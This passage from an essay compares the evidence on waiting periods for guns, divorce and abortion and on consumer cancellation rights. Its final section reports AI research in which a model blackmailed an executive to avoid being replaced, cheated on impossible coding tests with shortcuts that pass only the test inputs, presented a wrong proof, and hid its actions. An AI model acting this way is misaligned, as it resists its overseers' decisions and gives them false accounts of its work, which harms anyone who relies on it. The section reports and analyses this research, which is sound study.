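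*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), a preliminary paper, reached the opposite conclusion about age. It found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12 percent overall but by 40 percent among people over 55, the age group in which Ludwig and Cook had also found an effect. It found no switch to other methods.

The reported figures are hard to reconcile. A 37 percent fall in gun suicides among white people would reduce the total by more than 18 percent even if they accounted for only half of these deaths, unless gun suicides rose among everyone else. The reported 40 percent fall among older people also far exceeds the share of gun suicides that seem to involve a newly bought gun. So the smaller estimates seem more credible for now, and it remains unclear which age group benefits most.

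### People who already have a gun, or can get one elsewhere

A waiting period does not delay someone who already has a gun at home, so if waits work by interrupting purchases, they should have less effect where more households own guns. Donohue and colleagues found this pattern. In their model, the reduction in gun suicides shrinks by roughly 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in household gun ownership. Edwards and colleagues used background checks per person as a rough guide to how many guns a state has, and found the largest effects where checks were least common.

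Distance from a state without a waiting period also seems to matter. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from a social science data archive, describes a 2025 study in which Arnold and Priestley estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from such a state. This is evidence that the delay itself reduces suicides, because a statewide suicide-prevention campaign would presumably reach border counties as well. But Koenig and Schindler note that people must buy handguns in their home state, so those who crossed a border may have bought rifles or shotguns, or bought from someone who ignored the law.

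Repeals also help distinguish the mechanisms. A cooling effect should end as soon as buyers can take a gun home the same day. If waits work by keeping some people from owning guns, the benefit should fade slowly, because those people won't all buy guns right away. Edwards and colleagues found that the reduction in gun suicides persisted at first after a repeal, which fits the second explanation. However, they suggest that buyers and sellers may not have known about the change. Donohue and colleagues report that repeals raised gun suicides by roughly as much as new laws reduced them, and Hadah and colleagues also found an increase after repeals.

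Whether a waiting period stops a handgun purchase or only postpones it matters for years. In *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, Cummings and Koepsell compared 353 people who died by suicide and 117 homicide victims with similar people who had not died. Buying a handgun from a licensed dealer was associated with about twice the risk of either kind of death, and the risk was still higher more than five years after the purchase. People who buy handguns may already be at greater risk, so the guns may not account for all of the difference.

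## Waits before divorce and abortion: reflection or burden

Research on divorce and abortion can separate reflection from burden a little better than gun sales records, which can't show whether a buyer who never came back had changed his mind or just didn't want to make the second trip. Courts count both divorce applications and divorces, so researchers can see how many couples drop out in between. Many American states have made women wait before an abortion, but only some required an extra clinic visit, so researchers can compare waits with and without one.

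### South Korea's wait before divorce

Before 2005, a South Korean couple who agreed to divorce could complete the process within hours or by the next day. In March 2005, the Seoul Family Court began requiring a one-week wait, which it extended to three weeks a year later. Other courts followed at different times, and 46 of the country's 54 had a wait by May 2008 (Lee 2010, *Projection Bias in Divorce*). Many shortened it for couples who accepted free counselling. In June 2008, a national law set the wait at three months for couples with minor children and one month for everyone else, with exceptions for cases such as domestic violence.

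Lee compared areas where courts had introduced a wait with areas where they had not yet. If couples found the wait a burden, fewer of them should have applied for divorce. If they calmed down or learned something during the wait, just as many should have applied, but fewer should have gone through with it. Applications barely changed, while divorces fell by 4.7 percent. The published version, *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), reports the same pattern.

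This counts against hassle as the explanation, but not decisively, because a naive procrastinator would apply as before, expecting to finish the process, and then let it drop. Applications also rose by about 4 percent in the two months before a court introduced the wait, which suggests that some couples found the wait a burden, though the rise was only weakly significant.

Cooling down and learning something new would both leave applications steady and reduce divorces, so Lee tried to tell them apart by comparing seasons. The wait reduced divorces most in August and September, and had no significant effect from November to March. Lee argues that Korea's hot, humid summers make people more impulsive, whereas couples learn as much about their marriages in January as in August. But the monthly estimates are imprecise, and the difference between August and January could easily be due to chance.

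Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, offer better evidence that couples were calming down. They found that after the change, more couples cancelled their applications and completed divorces fell by about 9 percent. Couples who had already lived apart, or who had conclusive grounds for divorce, did not respond to the wait. If the wait worked mainly by being a nuisance, one might expect it to deter some of these couples too, though they may have wanted the divorce more and so put up with more nuisance.

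### Telling withdrawn divorces from postponed ones

A wait reduces the number of divorces at first even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 couples apply every month, and a new law makes them wait a month. There are no divorces in the first month, but from the second month on there are 100 again, as the previous month's applicants finish. If five in every 100 couples withdraw, there are 95 a month instead. The later monthly totals are therefore much better evidence of second thoughts than the early drop.

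Lee (2010) estimated that divorces fell by about 11 percent in the month a court introduced its waiting period, by 4 percent over the next six months and by 3 percent after that. The 3 percent figure is probably the best guide to how many couples withdrew for good.

The draft also reports that the national law cut divorces by about 20 percent, but its data end in December 2008, only six months after the law took effect. Parents who would previously have waited three weeks now waited three months, which pushed about ten weeks' worth of their divorces into 2009, or nearly 40 percent of those they would otherwise have completed in that period. If half of divorcing couples had young children, postponement alone would have reduced the total by about a fifth.

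A couple who withdraw can also apply again. If every couple who withdrew came back a year later, the number of divorces would then return to its old level. Wie and Kim report that the fall lasted over the long run, so most of these couples probably didn't return soon. Following individual couples would test this more directly.

Couples can also avoid a wait by using another type of divorce. In South Korea, a person can get a divorce from a judge by proving that the other spouse was at fault, and 22 percent of divorces in 2002 were of this kind. Lee's draft doesn't test whether more couples went to a judge once divorce by agreement required a wait.

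Since 2021, China has required couples who register a divorce by agreement to wait 30 days. Zhang and Zhang, in *The divorce cooling-off period in China*, blame the simple registration process for a rise in rash divorces, and report that registered divorces fell under the new law. But registrations would also fall if couples sued for divorce instead. An estimate of how many marriages the wait saved would have to include court-granted divorces and track the total well beyond the first few months.

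Very long waits may also keep older people from remarrying. Some American states used to make couples wait years for a divorce, and Wong (2021), in *Can't Wait Any Longer?*, studied what happened when they shortened the wait. Where states cut it to 18 months or less, older people became more likely to remarry and younger people less likely. Wong accepts that a long wait may save some marriages. But divorce leaves many older women poor, and remarriage is one of their main ways to recover, so a long wait may hurt them most.

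### One visit or two

The American evidence on abortion waits mostly predates 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and let states ban abortion, as Arkansas has done. Until then, about half the states required a woman to receive certain information and then wait, usually for 24 hours, before an abortion. Half of those states required her to hear the information in person, which meant two trips to the clinic instead of the one she needed where it could be given by phone, by post or online.

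Both kinds of law give a woman time to reflect, but only one adds a journey, so economists can use the difference to study hassle cost. Myers (2021) compared the two in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, using state laws and records from 1992 to 2018.

| Outcome | Wait with one visit | Wait with two visits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abortions in the second trimester | Up 3.2% in the first full year | Up 19.1% |
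| Abortions among the state's residents | No substantial lasting change | Down 8.9% |
| Births | Up 0.5% | Up 1.5% |

These are relative changes. On average, about 12 in every 100 abortions took place in the second trimester, so a 19 percent rise brings that to about 14.

Birth figures suggest that roughly three quarters of the missing abortions became births. Women in the United States had about one abortion for every five births, so births would have risen by about 1.9 percent if every missing abortion had become a birth, but they rose by 1.5 percent. Contraception, miscarriage or abortions outside the clinics could account for the rest of the missing abortions.

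Myers concludes that waits requiring two visits work as a burden. If women were using the time to reconsider, the number of trips shouldn't matter so much.

The small effect of a one-visit wait doesn't show that extra time would make no difference, because such a wait may give a woman hardly any extra time. She can hear the required information when she phones to book, and the 24 hours may run out before the clinic could have seen her anyway. A two-visit wait does add time, as well as travel. It also replaces the phone call with a conversation in person, which might be more persuasive.

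One way around this problem is to compare women who live at different distances from a clinic, because living far away makes a second trip harder but shouldn't make a woman more likely to reconsider. Myers divided American counties into four groups by distance from the nearest abortion provider. Two-visit waits raised births to women under 30 by 2.3 percent in the closest group, 2.8 and 4.9 percent in the next two, and 7.8 percent in the most distant.

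If women in remote counties had more doubts about abortion, and so were more likely to change their minds given time, one-visit waits should also have had more effect there, but they did not. This seems to be the strongest evidence that the journey itself stops some women.

Myers also found that two-visit waits raised births to young women by 4.5 percent in the poorest counties and 1.6 percent in the least poor. If the waits had led women to reconsider, births should have risen most in prosperous places, since people tend to have more children when times are good. This test is less convincing than the one based on distance, because it assumes that women who reconsider an abortion respond to the economy as other prospective parents do.

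Arkansas comes close to a direct test of the second visit because it already had a 24-hour wait. In April 2015 it lengthened the wait to 48 hours and required women to receive the information in person. *Another Day, Another Visit* (Altındağ and Joyce 2022) compares records of every abortion in the state in the months just before and after the change. Abortions immediately fell by 17 percent overall and by 13 percent among Arkansas residents. There was no such sudden drop in Arizona, Iowa or Minnesota, which didn't change their rules at the time.

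The second 24 hours seems unlikely to have changed so many minds, since women in Arkansas had already had a day to think, though it could have contributed to the fall. The figure for residents is the better guide because women from other states may have gone elsewhere. There is little sign that Arkansas women did so, as Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee together recorded 671 abortions among Arkansas residents in 2014 and 685 in 2016.

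### Later abortions and higher costs in Tennessee

In May 2015, Tennessee began to require a woman to see a physician in person and then wait at least 48 hours. All its neighbours already had waits, so crossing the border was not an easy way out. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, compared Tennessee with up to 26 other states. (Lindo had earlier been an expert witness in litigation over the law.)

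In 2014, 6.7 percent of abortions among Tennessee residents took place in the second trimester. The law raised this share by 3.2 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Since only one state had changed its law, Lindo and Pineda-Torres checked whether chance could explain the result by repeating the calculation for each of the other states, as if it had passed the law instead. In their main analysis, no other state showed as large a rise.

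They are less sure that the law reduced the number of abortions. The coefficients in their main table imply a fall of 12 to 14 percent with full controls, but about a fifth of the states showed a change at least that large in the same check. Still, the fall is close to the one in Arkansas and to earlier estimates for Mississippi. Myers cites three studies that estimated Mississippi's 1992 two-visit law reduced abortions among residents by 10 to 19 percent.

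Delay matters partly because abortion pills work best in the first nine weeks of pregnancy. Later procedures cost more and carry more risk, and fewer clinics offer them. Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that the extra appointment alone added $25 to $70 in clinic fees. With travel, lost wages and childcare, it could cost as much as $256. If the rule delayed a woman by several weeks, the total could reach $929, because she might need a more expensive procedure at a clinic further away. These figures are estimates for some women, not averages.

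The time and trouble are also out of proportion to the appointment itself. Myers quotes a woman in Alabama who had to take four or five hours out of her day for a 20- or 30-minute conversation. Software might book both appointments, but she would still have to travel to both.

### Who bears the burden

Three quarters of American abortion patients in 2014 had incomes below twice the federal poverty line. Myers cites a survey conducted in Arizona just before the state introduced a two-visit rule. Half of the women surveyed said that paying for the abortion was already keeping them from paying for food, bills or childcare that month. 31 percent expected that the rule would have delayed their abortion, and 9 percent expected that it would have prevented it, which is almost the same as Myers's estimate of the fall in abortions.

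Abortion waiting periods that require two visits raised births by 1.1 percent among white women, 2.7 percent among Black women and 4.4 percent among Hispanic women. The effect was about three times as large for women in their late twenties as for women in their early thirties.

In Arkansas, abortions fell most among unmarried women who already had children. These women have to find childcare twice and usually have little money. The fall was also large among women who had studied beyond high school, and proportionally larger among white women than among Black women, which fits the burden explanation less well. Among residents, though, the absolute fall was about twice as large for Black women, because their abortion rate was much higher to begin with.

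### What women in Utah decided

We can't tell from state records what anyone was thinking. For *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016) surveyed 500 women at the information visit Utah required, before any counselling. They asked each woman which option she preferred and how torn she felt about it, and they reached 309 of the women by phone three weeks later.

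At the start, 70 percent preferred an abortion and felt little conflict, 25 percent preferred one but were somewhat or very conflicted, and 5 percent preferred to have the baby. Three weeks later, 86 percent of those who answered had had an abortion and 8 percent no longer wanted one. Most of the others had miscarried, turned out not to be pregnant, or were still trying to get an abortion.

The 8 percent overstates how many women changed their minds. Of the 27 women who no longer wanted an abortion, were still deciding or had run out of time, 11 had preferred to have the baby from the start. The other 16, about 5 percent of the women who answered, might have moved away from preferring abortion, and nine of them had felt conflicted at the outset.

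It is hard to say how many of these women the wait influenced, if any. Roberts and colleagues had no comparison group. They cite research in which 2 to 7 percent of women at clinics with little or no waiting period also didn't go through with an abortion. Women who changed their minds may also have been less willing to take the follow-up call.

Some of them seem to have used the time. One cancelled about two days after the information visit and described talking herself out of reasons she had earlier thought were good. Four women said people in their lives had given them the support they needed, including one whose boyfriend had become more dependable. These four accounts look more like responses to new information than reflection.

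For most women, the wait seems to have confirmed their decision or only delayed it. Myers cites a later paper on the same women, in which fewer than 5 percent said the visit and the wait had made them less certain. When Roberts and colleagues asked what was hardest about waiting, 22 percent said they wanted it to be over, and 8 percent said they had begun to question their decision.

Utah's legal minimum was 72 hours, but women who had an abortion waited eight days on average, most often because the clinic had no earlier appointment. Only 6 percent of those who waited longer than the minimum said one reason was that they wanted more time to think. The information visit cost an average of $44. That is well below the Tennessee estimates, perhaps because Utah didn't require women to see a physician and let them make the visit at places that didn't perform abortions. To arrange the visit, 6 percent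 of the women had to tell someone, such as a boss or a relative, that they were seeking an abortion.

Only one of the 309 women surveyed was unable to have an abortion because the wait took her past the clinic's limit. The survey included only women who had reached the information visit, so it left out anyone who couldn't take the day off or find a lift. Its result can therefore be consistent with Myers's estimate that two-visit rules prevent about 9 percent of abortions.

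### Protecting a decision or obstructing one

When the Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in 1992, it reasoned that the wait helped make the decision well considered, at what was "surely a small cost". An abortion can't be undone, and three in ten of the women in Utah either felt conflicted or preferred to have the baby. On this view, a wait is worthwhile even if it changes few decisions. Steve Eliason, the legislator who sponsored Utah's law, made this case to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco: "Even if it's effective for a handful of people, what's the rush?" He said nobody had expected every woman to change her mind.

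Opponents argue that the law mainly delays women who have already decided, because most think the decision through before they call a clinic. A federal judge who blocked Tennessee's law in 2020 called the idea that women must calm down first "highly insulting and paternalistic", and noted that the state imposed no such wait on men. Roberts and colleagues add that clinics already encourage women who are conflicted to take more time. If clinics do this reliably, a mandatory wait adds little for the women it is supposed to help.

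The evidence partly answers Eliason's question. Delay pushes some women into later, more expensive procedures, and the second visit prevents others from having an abortion, especially those who are poor or live far from a clinic. The evidence doesn't show whether the women who reconsidered were better off, or how many of them it would take to justify the burden on everyone else. People who believe abortion is wrong may welcome fewer abortions whatever the cause, and it matters less to them whether the women changed their minds or couldn't get to the clinic.

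If the aim is reflection, though, the second visit is hard to defend, because a state could require several days between a phone call and a single appointment. North Carolina did roughly this in 2015, when it extended its one-visit wait from 24 to 72 hours. Comparing such states with those that kept a one-visit wait of 24 hours would test the effect of time without the extra journey, but Myers explains that most of the longer waits were too recent to make that easy.

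## Rights to cancel after a purchase

In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms of a loan secured by the borrower's home at least three days before the deal. By the time Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act that year, this waiting period had become a right to cancel. The borrower could sign at once and back out until midnight on the third business day. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, points out that Congress never explained the change. A borrower who lost interest during the three days would have ended up without a loan under the House's version, but under the act she has one unless she cancels.

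Other consumer laws let buyers cancel after the sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives Americans three days to cancel most door-to-door purchases. According to Good Morning America, the FTC's rule covers purchases of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary sales sites, while an ordinary car purchase is final. State laws also let buyers cancel gym memberships and dance lessons, among other things. In the European Union, a 2011 directive generally gives people fourteen days to cancel purchases they make online, by phone or at the door.

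The American rules were mainly a response to high-pressure selling in people's homes. A customer at home can't end a sales pitch by walking out, as she could in a shop, and she may feel that she owes a visitor some politeness. Sovern reprints an encyclopedia company's script in which the salesman assures the family that he isn't a salesman. A senator put the script on the record in 1968.

### Owning it while deciding

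A right to cancel gives a buyer the same chance to calm down after the salesman leaves as a waiting period does. But to use it she has to undo a decision, and by then she may be attached to what she bought.

Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a candy bar, then offered to swap. In the mug group 89 percent kept what they had, and in the candy group 90 percent did. If only taste had mattered, the percentages should have added up to about 100. Attachment can also begin before delivery. In another experiment, people who held a coupon for one restaurant option came to prefer that option before they had received anything else. Sovern adds that people tend to discard information suggesting that a decision they have made was wrong.

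Many sellers hold back the goods until the right to cancel has run out. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, 82 percent of buyers said their purchase had arrived after the three-day cancellation period. The delay probably weakens buyers' attachment to the product, but it also prevents them from trying it before the deadline. *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by Consumer Affairs Victoria, the Australian state's consumer agency, describes a couple who paid about A$8,000 for an educational program after a salesman told them their children were behind at school. The children later lost interest. The mother thought the ten days she had to cancel would not have helped, because the family needed longer to find out whether the program was useful.

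The model of procrastination predicted that some buyers would keep putting off a cancellation until the deadline, or miss it. In Victoria, people who cancelled often did so just after signing or just before the deadline. Those who cancelled late seem to have put it off as long as they could, though some may have been comparing offers.

### Cold days, dirty air and convertibles

Field data on purchases and returns can show whether passing states, such as feeling cold, lead people to buy things they later return. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) uses a catalogue company's orders for cold-weather items to estimate that a buyer is 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day of the order is 30°F lower. If 20 in 100 buyers normally returned their items, nearly 21 would do so after ordering on the colder day.

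The returns are better evidence of projection bias than the orders are. A cold morning might remind someone that she needs a coat, but that would give her no particular reason to return it. A higher return rate suggests that some people who ordered in the cold overestimated how much they would want the item. But returns could also rise because some buyers take a cold week as a sign of a hard winter and sensibly return the coat when the winter turns out mild, or because people who order in the cold choose in more of a hurry and get the size wrong.

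Chang, Huang and Wang, in *Something in the air*, studied health insurance in China, which buyers could cancel without charge during a cooling-off period. On days when air pollution was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, 7.2 percent more people bought insurance. Buyers were 4.0 percent more likely to cancel when the air during the cooling-off period was one standard deviation cleaner than on the day of purchase.

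The cancellations seem to have undone only a small part of the extra buying. Suppose 1,000 people buy a policy on a normal day and 100 of them later cancel. On a day with one standard deviation more pollution, 1,072 people buy. If the air then clears by the same amount, and the 4.0 percent is a proportional increase in the cancellation rate, about 111 of them cancel. That leaves about 60 of the 72 extra policies in force.

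It isn't clear that those 60 are mistakes. CUHK Business School's *Does air pollution prompt people to purchase insurance* describes research on nearly 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016, which concluded that news coverage of bad air reminds households that they do need the insurance. Chen, Yuan and Zhang likewise found, in *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, that higher pollution made people more likely to buy private health insurance once pollution data became public. Publishing the data should not have mattered if people were reacting only to the air they were breathing.

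The cancellations are harder to explain this way. A clear week barely changes how much bad air someone will breathe over the life of a policy, so a household that had learned something lasting about its risks should keep the insurance. But a reminder of those risks can fade, just as a mood can. If that is what happened, the buyers were right to take out the insurance on the smoggy day, and the cooling-off period let them drop cover they needed. The man who decides about an air conditioner in a cool week faces the same problem.

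The weather also affects sales of cars, which are a larger purchase. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) used records of more than 40 million vehicle transactions. According to LA Weekly's *This weather making you want to … shop?*, which reported on an earlier version of the paper, a 20-degree rise in temperature can increase sales of convertibles by more than 8 percent and reduce sales of black vehicles by 2.1 percent.

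NBER's *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* reports that convertibles' share of sales peaked in April in seven of eight years. That peak isn't evidence of bias, because someone who buys in April has the whole summer ahead of her. A more useful test compares warmer and cooler days at the same time of year, since a buyer can learn very little from one warm April day about the years she will own the car.

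Even this comparison leaves several explanations open. Busse and colleagues name present bias and salience as well as projection bias. With present bias, a buyer may give extra weight to the drive home with the roof down. With salience, the sunshine may draw her attention to the roof and away from the size of the boot. Shoppers who have already settled on a convertible may also pick a fine day to test one, in which case the weather affects only when they buy.

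American car buyers generally can't cancel a purchase, so these sales don't show how many would have. Used-car buyers in Victoria had three business days to cancel. In the state's survey, 15 percent of them had second thoughts at some point, but only four of the 133 people who had cancelled any purchase had cancelled a used car. Three days may also be too short if the fine weather lasts a week. The researchers suggest that laws could reward sellers for getting buyers into a "cool" state before they sign, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*.

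### How many buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses that they thought had to offer a right to cancel. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of that right. Among those 155, 35 percent said nobody cancelled within three days, another 29 percent put the rate below 1 percent, and 3 percent said at least a tenth of their customers cancelled.

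These are shares of businesses, not contracts, and they depend on what sellers remembered and were willing to admit. But older surveys also found very few cancellations. In 1981, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days. Another survey that year, of more than 1,400 consumers, found nobody who had used the FTC's rule.

The figures from Victoria are much higher. In 2008 the state's researchers surveyed 1,500 people, and about 8 percent had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. Only 43 percent had bought anything that came with such a right, so nearly one in five of those who could have cancelled did. The rate per contract must be lower, because one person may sign several contracts in two years. Most cancellations were of gas and electricity contracts, and four in five followed a phone call or visit from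 a salesperson.

The type of business may explain much of the difference. Of Sovern's 200 respondents, 175 were home improvement contractors. Builders in Victoria also said that customers almost never cancelled, because 12 to 15 weeks of quotes, soil tests and drawings came before the contract. They said 20 to 25 percent of customers might pull out during those weeks. Similarly, retirement village operators couldn't recall anyone using the three-day right to cancel after signing. The law already required at least 21 days between receiving the documents and signing.

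A low cancellation rate can mean that buyers had already waited before signing, and that those with doubts had dropped out by then. But the researchers interviewed only three builders, and an American who needs a new roof may well sign on the contractor's first visit.

### Satisfied, unaware or put off

Perhaps most buyers who don't cancel are content. In the 1981 consumer survey, only seven people said they had been dissatisfied before their purchase arrived. In Victoria, 24 percent of buyers had second thoughts, including 49 percent of those who had bought over the phone. But many of these doubts came long after the right to cancel had ended, when the product turned out to be worse than the sales pitch had suggested.

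Others may not know they can cancel. In Victoria, about a third of buyers did not know about the right when they bought. In Sovern's survey, 53 percent of the sellers who gave only a written notice said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also told customers about the right in person. Sovern concludes that the law should require sellers to tell customers about the right aloud.

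That may help, but the sellers chose whether to mention it, and a relaxed contractor who brings up the right may also be easier to cancel on. Some sellers clearly think mentioning it makes a difference. One told Sovern's team that it might "induce a cancellation". A company in Victoria used excitable free seminars to sell courses on getting rich. It had promoted its refund period only once, and its representative said that around 70 percent of the buyers then applied for a refund. This is one employee's recollection, but it suggests that when people buy in a hot state, many may regret it but not ask for a refund unless the seller mentions that they can.

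Of the dissatisfied buyers in Victoria who kept a purchase, only 3 percent said they hadn't known about the right to cancel. More said that the period had already ended (23 percent), that they hadn't thought about cancelling (16 percent), that it seemed too hard (9 percent), or that they felt intimidated by the seller (5 percent). Of the few dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey, about a quarter said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

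Cancelling takes effort and often involves an awkward conversation with the seller. In Victoria, 85 percent of those who cancelled had spoken to the seller. Dating agencies there said they phoned clients who tried to cancel, and one estimated that only a third went through with it after the call. An EU rule that applies from June 2026 requires sellers who make contracts online to provide an online function for withdrawing from them. This should make cancelling easier and spare buyers the conversation. If cancellations then rise sharply, effort and embarrassment were probably holding buyers back. If they hardly change, satisfaction or inattention would better explain why buyers don't cancel.

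Few people who cancelled in Victoria gave reasons that suggested they had needed to calm down. About 53 percent said the deal was of no benefit to them or they already had a better one, 35 percent said the seller had misled them or described the product badly, and only 12 percent mentioned pressure. One woman signed up with a new energy supplier at her door, then called her old supplier, which beat the offer. She needed time to make a phone call, and her feelings seem to have had little to do with it. Still, people who have calmed down may prefer to say they found a better deal than to admit that a salesman had carried them away.

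### What the right does to the sales pitch

Loewenstein and colleagues suggested that a right to cancel discourages pressure selling. If so, it could protect buyers even if nobody uses it. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says low use of the right could mean that businesses offer better deals, or that the right is "just not doing any good".

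At the FTC's hearings in the early 1970s, officials from several states said that complaints had dropped sharply after their states introduced such laws. But of the 68 complaints about door-to-door sales that Michigan's consumer council had received in a year, only seven involved a buyer who had tried to cancel within three business days. If even people angry enough to complain rarely cancel in time, dishonest sellers have little to fear from these laws. Honest sellers may not have needed the rule, since 81 percent of the 53 executives who remembered their companies' practices before it took effect said that customers could already cancel.

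Sellers respond when cancellations become expensive. A telecommunications company in Victoria found that 20 percent of its customers were cancelling, because its sales staff had been telling people they could sign now and decide later. The company told the staff to stop, and the cancellation rate fell to 5 percent.

A right to cancel can encourage people to buy because they expect to use it if they regret the purchase. Sovern cites research in which people overestimated how likely they were to use such a right. The law can therefore increase the number of hasty purchases as well as offer a way out of them.

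A few people use the same reasoning against the seller. One woman in Victoria had a mortgage broker in her home for nearly two hours and wanted him to leave. She asked whether there was a cooling-off period, and he said she had 48 hours. She signed, phoned the next morning to cancel, and then sent a fax.

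## Whether language models have hot states that time could cool

When a buyer has calmed down by the third day, the feeling has usually faded without any effort on her part. Pressure and emotional language also change what some language models do, so models may have something that works like a hot state. But the evidence so far suggests that this state depends on the text in the model's context. If so, waiting won't cool a model unless someone changes that text.

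### Emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers, which make up its internal activity. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic looked for emotions in the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and identified the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion.

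To check whether a pattern found this way responds only to emotional words, the researchers wrote messages that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose towards a fatal level, the "afraid" pattern, measured just before the model's reply, grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity. This is a little like showing people an infuriating film clip before the ultimatum game, except that steering doesn't change what the model reads. If the model chooses differently, the added pattern must have caused the change. But steering can make a pattern stronger than normal, so it doesn't show how much the pattern contributes to ordinary behaviour.

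Anthropic cautions that none of this shows whether a model feels anything. That question doesn't matter for a delay rule, which depends on whether the state changes the model's choices and whether the state passes.

### Blackmail and impossible code

In one evaluation, the model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The company's emails revealed that another AI system was about to replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of runs across scenarios like this. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. The released model rarely uses blackmail in these tests.

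Moderately strengthening the "anger" pattern made blackmail more common, but when it was strengthened a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail, so a model can behave worse when it is less nervous, much as a frightened person who calms down may stop taking a sensible precaution.

Anthropic also gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. One was to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern strengthened after each failed attempt and spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the numbers in the tests. The pattern subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" again increased cheating, and steering with "calm" again reduced it.

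When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning was composed and methodical, with no emotional wording. A rule that made a model stop only when its output looked agitated would miss these cases.

Newer models show similar patterns. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes a test run in which a software tool kept returning nothing. The model tried 847 times. Its "frustrated" pattern peaked early, while its "desperate" pattern built up gradually as the model tried stranger workarounds. In some other runs, similar patterns strengthened before the model cheated. Because these are observations of particular runs, they are weaker evidence that the patterns cause behavior than the steering experiments on Sonnet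 4.5.

Pressure that comes only from the prompt can also change a model's behaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave several models impossible coding tasks under different levels of pressure, and found that pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76. At that rate, a model that cheated in 20 percent of runs without pressure would cheat in about 31 percent with it. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the odds. Asking the models about cheating was a poor substitute for testing them, because their stated willingness to cheat was only weakly related to how often they did.

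### A desperate model or a desperate situation

The patterns may represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that people use the language of desperation to describe being stuck. A pattern drawn from stories about desperate characters could therefore track a situation, such as having few options left.

Some of the evidence for this comes from the Mythos Preview system card. When the model tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved, its "desperate" pattern weakened once it had settled on proving only a trivial case. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" patterns then strengthened as it presented a wrong proof. Since the model had achieved nothing, Peiris thinks it was more likely tracking its situation than having emotions. But people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so this example doesn't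 seem to favour either account.

She also notes that negative emotion patterns made Mythos Preview less likely to take destructive actions, while the "desperate" pattern made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cheat. This objection is also weak, because negative emotions have different effects in people too. Fear tends to make people avoid risks, while anger tends to make them take more. The "perfectionist" pattern is better evidence, because it describes a personality rather than an emotion, yet it restrained the model in much the same way as "paranoia".

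Peiris proposes measuring the emotion patterns in runs where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. The system card reports other measures for these runs, but not emotion patterns. If the emotion patterns stayed flat while patterns linked to concealment were active, something other than emotion would probably be driving the behaviour.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the situational account. The researchers extracted a pattern for a task going badly from everyday stories with no cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, this pattern strengthened before the model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in the Qwen model more than steering against desperation did. In GPT-OSS-20B, though, the pattern was about as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so the pattern alone can't be enough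 to cause cheating in that model.

Subtracting more of the pattern made the Qwen model treat failing tests as if they had passed. Steering can therefore remove information along with the pressure, whereas a person who calms down over a weekend normally still knows what made her angry.

On both accounts, what the model reads sets off the patterns, but the two accounts imply different ways to cool them. If the patterns work like emotions, making the model calmer should help, and adding "calm" did reduce cheating in Sonnet 4.5. If they only reflect the situation, a calmer tone may leave the cause in place, and somebody would have to change the task.

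### Telling a model that it is afraid

Researchers can also induce an emotion by writing it into the model's context. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) began by testing whether models' choices were consistent, for example whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Models that reasoned step by step before answering were more consistent than models that didn't.

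They then studied emotion, mostly in Qwen3-4B, a small model. A typical choice was between a guaranteed $5 and a 10 percent chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would take it. With no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B gambled almost exactly when the gamble was worth more on average than the guaranteed sum.

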